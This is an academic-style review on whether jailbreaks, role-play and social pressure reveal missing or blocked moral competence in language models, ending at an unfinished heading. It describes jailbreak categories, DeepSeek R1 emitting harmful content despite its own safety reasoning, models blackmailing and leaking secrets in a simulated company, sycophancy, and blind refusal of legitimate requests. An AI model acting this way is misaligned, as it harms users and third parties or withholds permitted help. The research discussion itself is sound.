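# Jailbreaks and persuasion as tests of whether AI moral competence is real

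## Moral competence, moral performance and the three kinds of pressure

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a large amount of human writing. A second stage, called post-training, shapes how the model responds and what it refuses. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. According to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, this training led models to express moral preferences close to those of many people, but also made them prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right.

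Refusals come largely from post-training too. A post-trained model will normally decline to help with a fraud and give a sensible answer to a question about the ethics of fraud. Yet models often abandon such judgments and refusals when users ask them to play a character, attack them with adversarial prompts or keep insisting. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the model never had any moral competence and its good answers were imitation, or whether it had the competence and failed to exercise it. Psychologists have long argued over similar failures in children and animals, using terms that come from the study of grammar.

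### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky gave the distinction between competence and performance its standard form in 1965. Competence was a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance was the use of that knowledge in real situations. Someone who gets a verb wrong in a long sentence because of distraction or a short memory still knows how verbs agree. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should respect the same distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a child who understands that other people can have false beliefs but fails a test of that understanding because of how the question is worded. The textbook adds that comparisons between people and models are often uneven, because human participants may get instructions and practice trials while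 the model gets only the question.

Chomsky's version relies on the idea of knowledge, and a sceptic can object that a program knows nothing in the human sense. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, by the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), avoids this objection by defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. This definition of competence does not require belief or experience, but it still excludes some systems. A model that answered addition problems from a table of memorised sums would lack competence at addition, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table. A model that had learned a general procedure would be competent, even if no human adds that way.

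Performance can be better or worse than competence. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence. A student who knows the material but freezes performs badly because of what psychologists call an auxiliary factor, a cause of failure that is not part of the ability under test. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models nearly always treat good results with suspicion but take bad results at face value.

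This distinction is harder to apply to morality than to arithmetic. Exam nerves are clearly separate from mathematical ability, but it is much less clear that weakness under pressure is separate from moral ability. A person who tells the truth only until somebody offers him money to lie lacks honesty, because resisting the money is a good part of being honest. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of model skills, takes this view. It treats moral reasoning as including both moral judgment and "moral motivation", and proposes testing the latter with adversarial prompts, role-play and pressure to produce harmful content. By that definition, a model that gives way lacks part of the skill, whereas Millière and Rathkopf's scheme leaves the question open until someone finds out what caused the failure. Much of the dispute about jailbreaks therefore depends on whether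 "under ideal conditions" means that nobody is trying to corrupt the model.

### Three definitions of moral competence

In a roadmap published in *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, start from Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. According to the UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, they define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as doing so on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but less so when the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model's answers should depend on whether there is a surprise party to protect, but not on the day of the week. The definition excludes right answers given for no reason and right answers that a model has merely picked up from its training text,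 which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence differently, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Although this definition seems to concern conduct, the team scored only written analyses, on five points: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, attaching reasons to them, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what further information would help. In the first experiment, 590 people compared answers to twelve published cases, and none of the six models did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five points. The second experiment used new cases that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. Because the models only wrote answers in both experiments, the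 results don't show whether their reasoning would guide their actions.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher and co-author of that study, has since separated the two in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and divides it into analytical and practical competence. Analytical competence is recognising and understanding reasons, and so knowing which actions they support. Practical competence is being disposed to take those actions. Someone may know what is right and be disinclined to do it, or may do the right thing by instinct but be hopeless at explaining the reasons.

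Models' analytical competence now looks strong. In a later test with 1,000 cases, Lazar's group found that frontier models picked out much the same relevant features whether or not the text contained distractions, so the weakness that appeared in 2025 seems largely to have gone. Lazar allows that the test may not be hard enough to separate good models from very good ones. He is more tentative about practical competence. He suspects there is no fundamental obstacle to it, but says most of his group's work so far has been on analytical competence.

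A model that judges well and acts badly is competent on Lazar's analytical definition and incompetent on his practical one. It would score highly on the test that Kilov and colleagues ran, but their opening definition counts against it, or at least gives it no credit for analysis that doesn't affect its behaviour. On Haas and colleagues' definition, the result depends on which outputs are examined, because the model might give moral advice for good reasons and write a fraudulent letter in spite of them. Researchers can therefore agree on every fact about such a model and still disagree about whether it is "morally competent". The definition from the *Nature* roadmap is the better general one because it rules out both lucky and recited answers, but it needs Lazar's distinction between analytical and practical competence when a model's judgements and actions diverge.

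None of these definitions makes the model a responsible agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes moral competence from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and be accountable for one's conduct. It also points out that anyone who reserves "competence" for beings with motives and concern for others will immediately deny that current models have it. Jailbreak experiments are therefore of interest only under a less demanding definition, in which competence is a capacity that a system might or might not have, regardless of its inner life.

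### Role-play, jailbreaks and social pressure

A harmless example helps to keep the cases apart. A user tells a model that he wants £2,000 for a holiday from his aunt, who is 84 and lives on a pension. He plans to tell her that the money is for dental surgery, and he asks whether that would be wrong. The model says it would, because a lie would lead her to give up money she may need, and she would have no chance to accept or refuse the real request. He still asks for help writing her a letter with the dental surgery story. The model declines and offers to help him ask her honestly.

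The user might next try role-play. He asks the model to take on a persona, a character whose voice and views it adopts, such as a charming scoundrel in a comic novel who defends lying to aunts. If the model writes the speech, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong, since novelists often write such speeches without sharing the views in them. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest treating all dialogue with a language model as role-play, a proposal that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adopts. Lazar similarly describes post-training as bringing forward one of the billions of personas that a model could produce. If that is right, the courteous assistant that condemned the lie was also a persona, and the user has swapped one for another.

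A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce something it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks disguise the purpose of a request, some spread it over several innocent-looking steps, and some surround it with other text that makes a refusal less likely. A user who turns to a jailbreak no longer cares what the model thinks of his plan and just wants the output. Many jailbreaks use a fictional character as a disguise, so they overlap with role-play. But someone who asks for a villain's speech may want only the speech, whereas a jailbreak always aims at output the model would otherwise refuse.

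The last kind, social pressure, involves no trick. It is an appeal to authority, majority opinion or the user's own wishes that adds no reason bearing on the question. The nephew says that he is a financial planner, that everyone in the family does this and that the model's attitude has hurt him. All of this may be true, but the aunt is still just as deceived. If he instead reports that she once told the whole family to stop explaining what they want money for, that is relevant, though it hardly settles the question. A model that took it into account would be doing what Haas and colleagues ask of a competent one. Persuasion itself is therefore no threat to moral competence. The problem arises when a model changes its answer even though the relevant reasons have not changed. Lazar discusses this as a matter of robustness, the property of giving the same output when nothing morally relevant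 in the input has changed, and he counts sycophancy as a failure of robustness.

### Changed judgment and changed conduct

Giving way to any of these pressures can mean either of two failures. The model may change its judgment and reply that, on reflection, the story about the dentist is acceptable. Or it may change its conduct and write the letter, though it would still call the lie wrong if asked. ("Judgment" here means the verdict a model gives in its own default voice, and implies nothing about conviction.) A change of judgment casts doubt on the model's grasp of the moral considerations, whereas a change of conduct leaves that grasp untested and casts doubt on whether the model acts on its verdicts.

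The three kinds of pressure differ in whether they usually test moral judgment or moral conduct. Experiments on social pressure tend to repeat the moral question after the user has pushed back, so they record judgment. Jailbreak experiments record conduct, and a researcher who scores only whether the model produces the forbidden output learns nothing about its moral verdict. Role-play experiments can record either, but they are the hardest to interpret because a verdict the model gives in character may differ from the one it would give as itself.

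There is good evidence that models do not always act on their moral judgments. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment that placed models in a simulated company and gave them access to email and confidential information, along with goals that conflicted with the company's. Models from every developer in the experiment sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets, although these models score well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgment. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the moral explanations of 13 models with the actions they chose and found mismatches in some of them.

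A model can also behave correctly without moral competence. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali collected cases in which users want to get round a rule that is unjust, illegitimate or absurd, along with control cases in which a refusal would be justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both. They were right to refuse in the control cases, but refusals that do not vary with the reasons for them are poor evidence that the models acted on those reasons. A jailbreak that defeats such a refusal may therefore have overcome a habit rather than a moral judgment.

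A model's conduct can also change without pressure. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests models on a case somewhat like the aunt's. A technical-support agent has instructions to recommend upgrades to customers whose plans don't suit them, and a confused elderly customer has already turned one down because of her budget. The price of the upgrade rises in five steps from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension, and at each step the agent sees the same facts in five different wordings. Nobody pleads with the agent or attacks it. The researchers accept either choice as defensible and measure only whether the agent chooses consistently. Across this scenario and two others, with nine frontier models, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points at the same level of stakes. Attributing a reversal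 to pressure therefore requires a control in which the wording of the request changes but there is no pressure.

Suppose the control is in place, and the model that condemned the lie to the aunt still writes the letter. One view is that the model never had moral competence, only an ability to produce the right words, and that pressure has exposed this. Another is that it has the competence but something blocked it, as nerves can stop a student from giving answers they know. A third is that, for safety, hidden competence matters less than reliability under pressure, meaning how often the system behaves acceptably when someone or something pushes it not to.

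## The view that giving way shows missing competence

On this view, the model that condemned the lie to the aunt and then wrote the letter never had moral competence. Its training gave it a habit of condemning such lies and another of writing what users ask for, but no way to decide which should prevail. The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) gives the fullest defence of this view in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. A year earlier, he and Rathkopf had warned researchers against taking models' bad results at face value, but here he argues that the bad result of a successful jailbreak does reveal a missing capacity. He leaves aside whether models have values and argues that they lack normative deliberation, the ability to notice when norms conflict and to reason about which should give way.

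### Conflicting norms and shallow dispositions

AI developers have largely converged on three norms for chatbots: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Problems arise in a normative conflict, when two norms require incompatible actions. The nephew's letter is an example, since helpfulness favours writing it and harmlessness favours declining. Honesty conflicts with harmlessness when true information is dangerous, and helpfulness conflicts with honesty when a user would rather hear agreement. Millière therefore also treats sycophancy as a conflict that the model has resolved badly.

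People often face such conflicts and usually resolve them by weighing the considerations against each other. Millière borrows the philosopher W. D. Ross's 1930 distinction between prima facie duties, which count in favour of an action but can be outweighed, and what a person ought to do all things considered. Someone who could avert a serious accident by breaking a promise has a duty to keep the promise and a stronger duty to avert the accident. They should break the promise, and nobody would conclude from this that they don't understand promises.

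Jailbreaks exploit the same kind of conflict. Millière sorts them into four groups, which attackers often combine. One group disguises a request with odd spelling, a code or a little-used language. Another supplies examples of bad behaviour for the model to continue, and a third assigns it a persona. The fourth sets the model's norms against each other, and he considers this by far the most effective and the hardest to fix. The user may give the harmful output a worthy purpose, such as education, and stress the downsides of refusing, or may build a fiction in which harmlessness seems not to apply, so that the model never registers a conflict.

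Millière argues that post-training doesn't prevent this because it strengthens only first-order dispositions. Training on human preferences reinforces tendencies to answer a certain kind of prompt in a certain way, but doesn't add a higher-order process that monitors those tendencies and decides between them. He calls the result shallow partly because the unwanted abilities remain. Research he cites found that preference training mainly changes the first few words of a response to a sensitive prompt, and that a little further training, even on benign examples, can bring harmful behaviour back.

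The dispositions are also shallow in that they generalise only locally. A model that has learned to refuse to explain how to build a bomb will probably also refuse for a missile, but it may comply when the request is framed unlike anything in its training data. Developers can train against that framing, but attackers then look for another. When a prompt triggers both the disposition to help and the disposition to avoid harm, the model doesn't weigh one against the other. The output depends on which disposition the wording triggers more strongly, so an attacker can succeed without showing that the harm is justified.

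Libert and colleagues found that a model's coherence in one of their three scenarios did not predict its coherence in the others. This fits the view that models have only a collection of habits tied to particular situations, but it could also happen if the scenarios differed in difficulty.

Millière lists four things that a system must do, at a minimum, to count as deliberating about norms:

- detect conflicts between norms reliably, even in unfamiliar contexts;
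- assess accurately how relevant and how strong each norm is in the case at hand, considering how immediate, severe and widespread the consequences could be;
- resolve the conflict in a principled way, by explicitly weighing the considerations;
- behave consistently with the outcome of that reasoning.

Millière's list requires consistent behaviour, so a system that detected, assessed and resolved every conflict correctly but then acted against its own conclusion would fail, even though it would have what Lazar calls analytical competence. Anyone who regards acting on a conclusion as performance rather than competence will reply that this system lacks competence only because of how the list defines it.

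### The demonstrations on DeepSeek R1

Reasoning models seemed to be a possible answer to this criticism, because developers train them to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they reply. Millière tried several jailbreaks on R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. R1 was among the best reasoning models of its time, was free to use, and showed its full trace.

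Jailbreaks that set norms against each other still worked. In some transcripts, the reasoning trace mentioned a need to check for safety concerns or to avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes, but the answer supplied the harmful content anyway. In another case, R1 refused in its answer but had already written out the dangerous information in its reasoning. When Millière asked it to deliberate in writing about whether some hateful material would be permissible, R1 concluded that it should decline, but produced the material while assessing it. He infers that the safety concerns in the trace had little causal effect on what the model wrote.

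These individual demonstrations on a 2025 model show that such failures happen, but not how often, and they are weak evidence about models released since. The figures that Millière cites for OpenAI's o1, another early reasoning model, are mixed. On StrongReject, a benchmark of jailbreaks, o1 failed to resist 28% of attacks. That is far too many for safety, but fewer than for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. On a public platform where people compete to break models, attacks succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. If the reasoning did help on the benchmark, o1 may have had a weak capacity to weigh norms rather than none. Millière himself sees promise in deliberative alignment, a method that trains models to reason about safety policies before answering.

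The transcripts also don't show whether R1 failed to weigh the norms or weighed them badly. Any system that resolves conflicts has to let one consideration prevail over another, so "the stronger disposition won" could describe a careful judge as well as a reflex. But a careful judge weighs each consideration by the reasons for it. The case for helping should grow when more good is at stake, but not merely because the user describes the same good more movingly. Testing for this requires varying the reasons and the wording separately, which Millière's demonstrations don't do.

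Millière's position here is in some tension with his earlier work. People who fall for manipulation are often under time pressure or mental strain, which are auxiliary factors, and Millière replies that AI systems are not subject to the same constraints. He may be right about those two, but the definition he and Rathkopf gave covers any cause of failure outside the ability being tested. A model could be free of time pressure and mental strain and still be affected by auxiliary factors that no human has.

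### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues raise a similar doubt by asking what a model's good answers prove. It is hard to rule out that the model is merely recalling those answers from its training text because, according to the UAB Reporter, models have in effect memorised the internet, including the moral test questions that experts devised for people and the published commentary on the answers.

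The design of language models doesn't show whether they are morally competent either. As Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) summarise the point in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, nothing in the architecture guarantees that the process producing a moral answer has the structure of the reasoning the answer seems to express. This is a problem about evidence, so some models may still be competent. May, a co-author of the roadmap, goes further and says he doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

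Haas and colleagues want to expose imitation by testing models on questions they have not encountered before. The news article *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one of their examples, in which a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The son would be the genetic half-brother of the child he is raising. The case resembles incest on the surface but raises different ethical issues. A model that matched surface patterns might condemn it as incest, whereas a model that responded to reasons would distinguish it from incest, because no relatives are having sex, and would address issues such as consent or what the family should tell the child.

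A model could still get a strange case right by luck, so the roadmap also calls for evidence that the right considerations drive the answers. Researchers would vary the details of each scenario, some morally relevant and some not, and check that the verdict changes only in response to the relevant ones. They would also vary the wording and format of the question. The roadmap cites research in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they wrote a short reply or chose from a list of options.

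Jailbreaks and tests for imitation are both usually called "adversarial", but a test for imitation uses a question that is hard to answer by rote, while a jailbreak tries to extract a forbidden output. A model could handle the sperm donation case, and many like it, and still write the nephew's letter under pressure. The facsimile problem therefore supports the missing-competence view only indirectly. Recited answers might well fail under pressure, but a real ability can too.

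Researchers have begun to run such tests, with mixed results. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as a Reflection of Human Cognition*, slightly changed the wording of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The agreement between human and model ratings fell significantly, though the drop varied by model. The drop would make sense if the earlier agreement came partly from the models' familiarity with the published versions.

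Henselmans and colleagues obtained a result that is harder for the sceptic to explain. They gave nine frontier models 200 ambiguous dilemmas, let each model reach its own verdict, and then asked it the critical questions for the type of argument it had used. For an argument from consequences, one such question is how likely those consequences are. They reasoned that a model that only imitates moral competence should fail when someone challenges the specific steps of its argument. On the whole the models did not fail, and their defences scored well above the minimum on every measure. Two of the nine models did the scoring, so the scores may be somewhat lenient. And for every model whose reasoning the team could compare with its final justification, the two relied on different types of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas, which is a reason to doubt that the justification always matches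 what led to the verdict.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that some apparent incompetence comes from the way researchers ask. They re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers wrote checklists of the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. In a sample of 100 cases, open-ended answers from three frontier models scored between 68% and 72% against those checklists. When the same models wrote their own checklists, they captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content. A very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, captured 81%, so the measure barely separates strong models from weak ones. Still, these results make it hard to maintain that models give way because they are unaware of the moral considerations. Millière instead locates the fault in how models weigh those considerations.

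### Mature moral language

Aryan Kasat, Smriti Singh and colleagues suspect that models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without learning to do it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* uses the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which sorts moral justifications into six stages. People at the lowest stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, those in the middle to social expectations and rules, and those at stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles. Thirteen models answered six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case about stolen food. The team posed each dilemma in three versions, one plain, one with an instruction to reason step by step, and one with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned the more than 600 responses to stages.

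Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for people in the study's reference figures. Only 10% of the responses were at stage 4, where half of people reason. The averages for each dilemma ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61, and the three ways of asking made no significant difference. Even the smallest model averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They hypothesize that post-training rewards talk of rights and dignity, so models learn to talk this way without the development that leads people to do so.

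High scores alone are weak evidence of this. A moral philosopher would probably also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas, and a system that learned from books has no obvious reason to pass through the stages of childhood. Kasat and colleagues concede that their interpretation could be circular, because Kohlberg's top stages resemble the reasoning that post-training rewards, and the judging models went through such training too. As a partial control, they point to a coding model with less moral training, which they say scored lower, but its average of 5.33 was higher than GPT-4o's 5.22.

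The mismatches between justification and choice are better evidence, because they appeared when nobody was pressing the models. Justifications and choices were fairly closely associated across the sample (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But three models in particular, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to combine high-minded arguments with choices that the team classed at stage 3 or 4. Classifying choices this way is questionable because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people at the same stage can make opposite choices.

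DeepSeek R1 was among the models with the smallest mismatch between stated reasons and choices. The reasons and choices mostly agreed when it faced a plain dilemma, but they no longer agreed in Millière's jailbreaks. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that R1's reasons had some connection to its choices and that this connection failed under attack.

### The arithmetic analogy

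A different argument requires no judgment about whether a model's reasoning is sincere. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) compare moral judgment with addition. A system that gives 4 for 3+1 and 5 for 1+3 cannot add, and we can tell without reading its working. Similarly, they argue, a model's moral reasoning is flawed if a morally irrelevant change leads it to conflicting verdicts on the same dilemma. They count as irrelevant any unrelated remarks, the user's preferred answer, and the order and number of messages that present the considerations. In their experiments, models ignored the unrelated remarks, but the other changes sometimes altered their judgments.

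The analogy with addition holds only if the change is irrelevant. For addition, a theorem guarantees that the order of the numbers makes no difference, but in ethics someone has to judge whether a detail matters, and that is also a moral judgment. Some of these judgments are easy. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and no moral theory gives weight to labels.

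The user's own view is less clear-cut. Suppose a man asks whether he should care for his father at home and adds that he thinks he should. His opinion tells an adviser something about which choice he could live with. Tennant and colleagues accept that an adviser needs to understand a user's preferences, and object only to inventing arguments for the conclusion the user wants. A changed verdict alone doesn't show whether the adviser took the user's preferences into account or invented arguments to suit them.

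Sums also have one right answer, whereas Tennant and colleagues deliberately used dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. When the considerations are almost balanced, a slight influence can change the verdict, and a person who wavers may still understand the case perfectly well. Competent people also make occasional mistakes in arithmetic, as when a tired accountant writes 5 for 1+3. So a reversal is strong evidence against competence when it recurs systematically and one side of the case clearly outweighs the other, as with the lie to the aunt.

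Libert and colleagues' monotonicity test avoids part of this difficulty. As a single harm grows and everything else stays the same, a model may change its verdict at some threshold, but it may not change back. The support agent would fail if it recommended the upgrade to the elderly customer at a trivial fee, held back at a moderate one and recommended it again at half her pension. Researchers can apply the test without agreeing on the right threshold, as long as they agree that more of the same harm is worse.

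The analogy fits some jailbreaks much better than others. Putting a request into code leaves its moral content unchanged, so a model that refuses the plain version and complies with the coded one is like the system that cannot add. But the attacks of most interest to Millière usually add something, typically a purpose such as teaching, and purposes are morally relevant. This is like changing 3+1 to 3+2, so a different answer is not a contradiction. Millière therefore has to argue that the model gave the purpose far too much weight. That requires saying how much weight it deserved, which is easy when the output is a recipe for a weapon and harder when it is a villain's speech in a novel.

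### Recognising the ruse when asked

Models may give way because they don't recognise a pretext. When a far-fetched story ends in a request for dangerous instructions, most people would realise that the story is an excuse for the request, but a model with a patchy grasp of human motives might not. The failure would then come from the model's limited knowledge of the world, and would not test its ability to handle norms.

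Millière replies that many successful pretexts are plausible, and that the conflict would remain even if they were true. A pupil who really needed debating practice still shouldn't receive hate speech. When someone asks a model directly whether a far-fetched story is plausible, it readily identifies the story as unusual. Models can also detect deception in fiction and reason about people's intentions. He concludes that they have the relevant knowledge but weigh the norms badly.

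This rules out simple ignorance, but it supports the rival view at least as well. A model that recognises the ruse when asked, but gives way to it during the attack, has an ability it didn't use, like the student who froze in the exam. The result would favour Millière's view only if the direct question showed that the model can't weigh norms, and asking whether a story is odd doesn't test that. A better test would describe the request and its supposed purpose, then ask what an assistant ought to do. Bad answers across unfamiliar cases would be evidence that models can't weigh norms. Good answers would show that they can, at least when not under attack, and that the attack must have disrupted something else. Lazar's findings on analytical competence give some reason to expect good answers.

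Millière could object that a direct question is a hint. Someone who spots a swindle only after a friend asks whether it might be one is not good at spotting swindles, and his list requires models to detect conflicts in unfamiliar contexts, where nobody points them out. This objection is fair for a model that misses the conflict altogether, but less convincing for R1, whose trace included safety concerns without any hint from the user. R1 may have learned to produce those words in training without their affecting its answer. Or it may have recognised the harm and complied because its tendency to help was stronger. The transcripts are consistent with both explanations, and telling them apart requires evidence about what happens inside a model while it complies.

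## The view that competence is present but blocked

A model that mentions a danger in its reasoning and then ignores it may still be able to weigh that danger properly. Something about the task, or something else in the model, may have stopped that ability from affecting the answer. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar take a similar view in *Beyond Verdicts*, where they argue that language models understand morality far better than they behave. They call the difference a "capability overhang". Defending this view requires showing that models have the ability and identifying what blocks it.

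### Auxiliary factors in language models

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model always lacks a competence if it fails a test of it. They accept that failures are evidence of missing competence, but describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can also cause a model to fail.

One obstacle is a task demand, something a test requires besides the ability it aims to measure. To find out whether a model follows English grammar, researchers can ask it to choose between "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" by replying with a number. They can also skip the question and check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the second method often gives better results, because judging sentences on request is an extra task. Similarly, Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model that can't answer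 a false-belief test in the required format may still assign the right answer a higher probability. For a moral counterpart, suppose the nephew writes his request in a cipher. The model now has to decode the message as well as decide what to do about it, and it might miss the deception because of that extra work.

Another factor is a limit on computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to supply the missing noun in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, and needed larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Similarly, a model that must answer the nephew immediately might agree to write the letter, but decline if it could first work out who would lose the money. This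 factor doesn't easily explain DeepSeek R1's failures, since R1 reasoned at length before complying.

The last factor is interference between mechanisms. Researchers have trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks memorise particular sums and also develop a general procedure, but the memorised answers disrupt the procedure on new sums until further training removes them. During that period, the networks have the competence but still make mistakes. The model that wrote the nephew's letter might likewise contain one process that identifies the lie as wrong and another, strengthened by training for helpfulness, that produces whatever users ask for. Of the three factors, interference is the most plausible explanation of jailbreaks that set norms against each other.

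### Millière's two positions

Interference sounds very much like Millière's own account of jailbreaks, in which the stronger disposition wins. Yet he concludes that the competence is missing.

Millière's two papers are compatible if they concern different competences. Recognising that a lie would harm the aunt is one ability, and deciding between that harm and the nephew's wishes is another. A strong tendency to help is an outside obstacle to the first ability, but coping with that tendency is what the second ability is for. Millière's claim is about the second ability, which a model lacks if it always gives in to the tendency, even if it recognises the harm every time.

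Millière's argument for that claim still falls short of the standard he set with Rathkopf. They wrote that the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure is to look inside the model, but Millière relies on R1's transcripts, which fit both a missing competence and an overridden one. His point that AI systems escape time pressure is also doubtful, because limited computation is a close counterpart, and he and Rathkopf include it in their own list. He can consistently treat jailbreaks as evidence of a missing competence, but he hasn't ruled out the alternatives he helped describe.

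### Masked dispositions and general abilities

Millière and Rathkopf write that auxiliary factors can "mask or suppress" a competence. Philosophers use "mask" in a similar sense when they discuss dispositions. A wine glass packed in thick foam won't break if someone drops the box, but it is still fragile, because its fragility depends on how the glass is made and the foam doesn't change that.

A jailbreak resembles the foam in one respect. It changes the text the model receives but not the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by its training. If the nephew opens a new conversation and asks plainly, the same model will condemn the lie again, so whatever led it to do so the first time is still there. But Millière can accept this. He agrees that models have a disposition to refuse and objects only that it is shallow, and a memorised list of forbidden requests would also survive a jailbreak.

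A related distinction is between general and specific abilities. A pianist in a room without a piano lacks the specific ability to play there and then, but she keeps her general ability to play. Similarly, a model might be unable to decline under a particular attack and still be able, in general, to weigh one norm against another. This defence has a limit, because a general ability has to work in a reasonable range of circumstances. Someone who can play only one piece, alone, on her own piano, can barely play. If models judged well only when nobody disagreed with them and the question looked familiar, it would be misleading to say they had a general ability that circumstances kept blocking.

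### Evidence of analytical competence

The best evidence that models have a moral competence that can be blocked comes from Lazar's group. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 1,000 cases, in settings from personal relationships to public institutions. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without added distractions. These were emotional stories about something else, irrelevant details, or the record of an unrelated chat.

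The team converted each list into a numerical representation of its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. Lists for the clean and noisy versions of a case had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A very small model that the team included as a check scored about as low as unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

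Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could get a high score by giving the same generic list every time. The comparison with unrelated cases offers some protection, because such a model's lists would also match across those cases. A more serious worry is that the distractions often changed how many features a model listed, and the similarity score may be too coarse to show whether one crucial feature, such as the aunt's small income, had dropped out. The distractions also didn't push the models toward a different answer. The study therefore supports the claim that models notice what matters, but it doesn't show what they do about it under pressure.

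Zhu and Lazar's work on checklists addresses a later step, turning the facts of a case into considerations. They showed that models' own checklists cover most of what philosophers put in theirs, and examined why models' open-ended answers had scored so much lower on *MoReBench* (2025). That benchmark has 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Its instructions asked for criteria that most good answers would meet. When Zhu and Lazar had a model check the 11,450 public criteria, it flagged 44% as too narrow. After models rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89 out of 100.

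Lazar concludes that reasoning well about a single case in text is "either solved or solvable". Some of the rise in scores probably came from making the test easier, since Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored within a point of GPT-5.4. Even so, a model could hardly meet these criteria without being able to state the relevant considerations. It is reasonable to claim that models match experts at written analysis of tidy cases, although Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that they have no scores for human analyses to compare.

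Another of Lazar's studies is less favourable to the view that competence is merely blocked. He, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury took statements with a feature that could increase by degrees and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most worth choosing. Models then chose between each version and an unrelated statement. A model with coherent preferences should choose a version more often as it becomes more worth choosing. A base model, which has had no post-training, scored 10% for coherence, and the best models scored between 70% and 80%. The models were more coherent on subjects close to their alignment training.

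Lazar hypothesizes, but has not yet tested, that post-training strengthens one persona in situations close to its training data, and that further away the model falls back into the base model's jumble of preferences. If he is right, a sufficiently strange jailbreak would put the model in a situation where it never had competence, rather than block competence it had. This is close to what Millière believes.

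### Blind refusal and post-training

A model can also refuse when it should help, and here Lazar argues directly that this isn't due to a lack of ability. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 model configurations on their set of cases in which users had good reason to get round a rule. In one, a journalist wanted to get round an authoritarian government's censorship. The models failed to help in 75.4% of such cases, yet in 57.5% of them they discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed.

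Lazar says he and his colleagues think these refusals come from post-training, not from a limit on what models can do. On his account, post-training makes models too deferential to authority, so they habitually refuse even when they can see what is wrong with a rule. Some of the results fit this account. The GPT-5.4 models helped in only 8% to 11% of the cases, while Grok-4 helped in 58%, so developers' choices seem to matter a great deal. Letting GPT-5.4 reason first made no real difference (9.7% with reasoning, 9.9% without), so too little computation is an unlikely cause.

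However, the study compares finished models with one another, not with the same models before post-training, so it doesn't isolate post-training as the cause. Pattison and colleagues' figure of 57.5% also counts models that discussed a rule's authority but decided the rule was binding, so it isn't the share of cases in which a model recognized that a rule was bad. Human reviewers found that the scoring model tended to over-report such discussion. Lazar's explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is correct that a trained habit of refusing can override a model's analysis, it is more credible that a trained habit of helping could do the same in jailbreaks.

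### How much one failure shows

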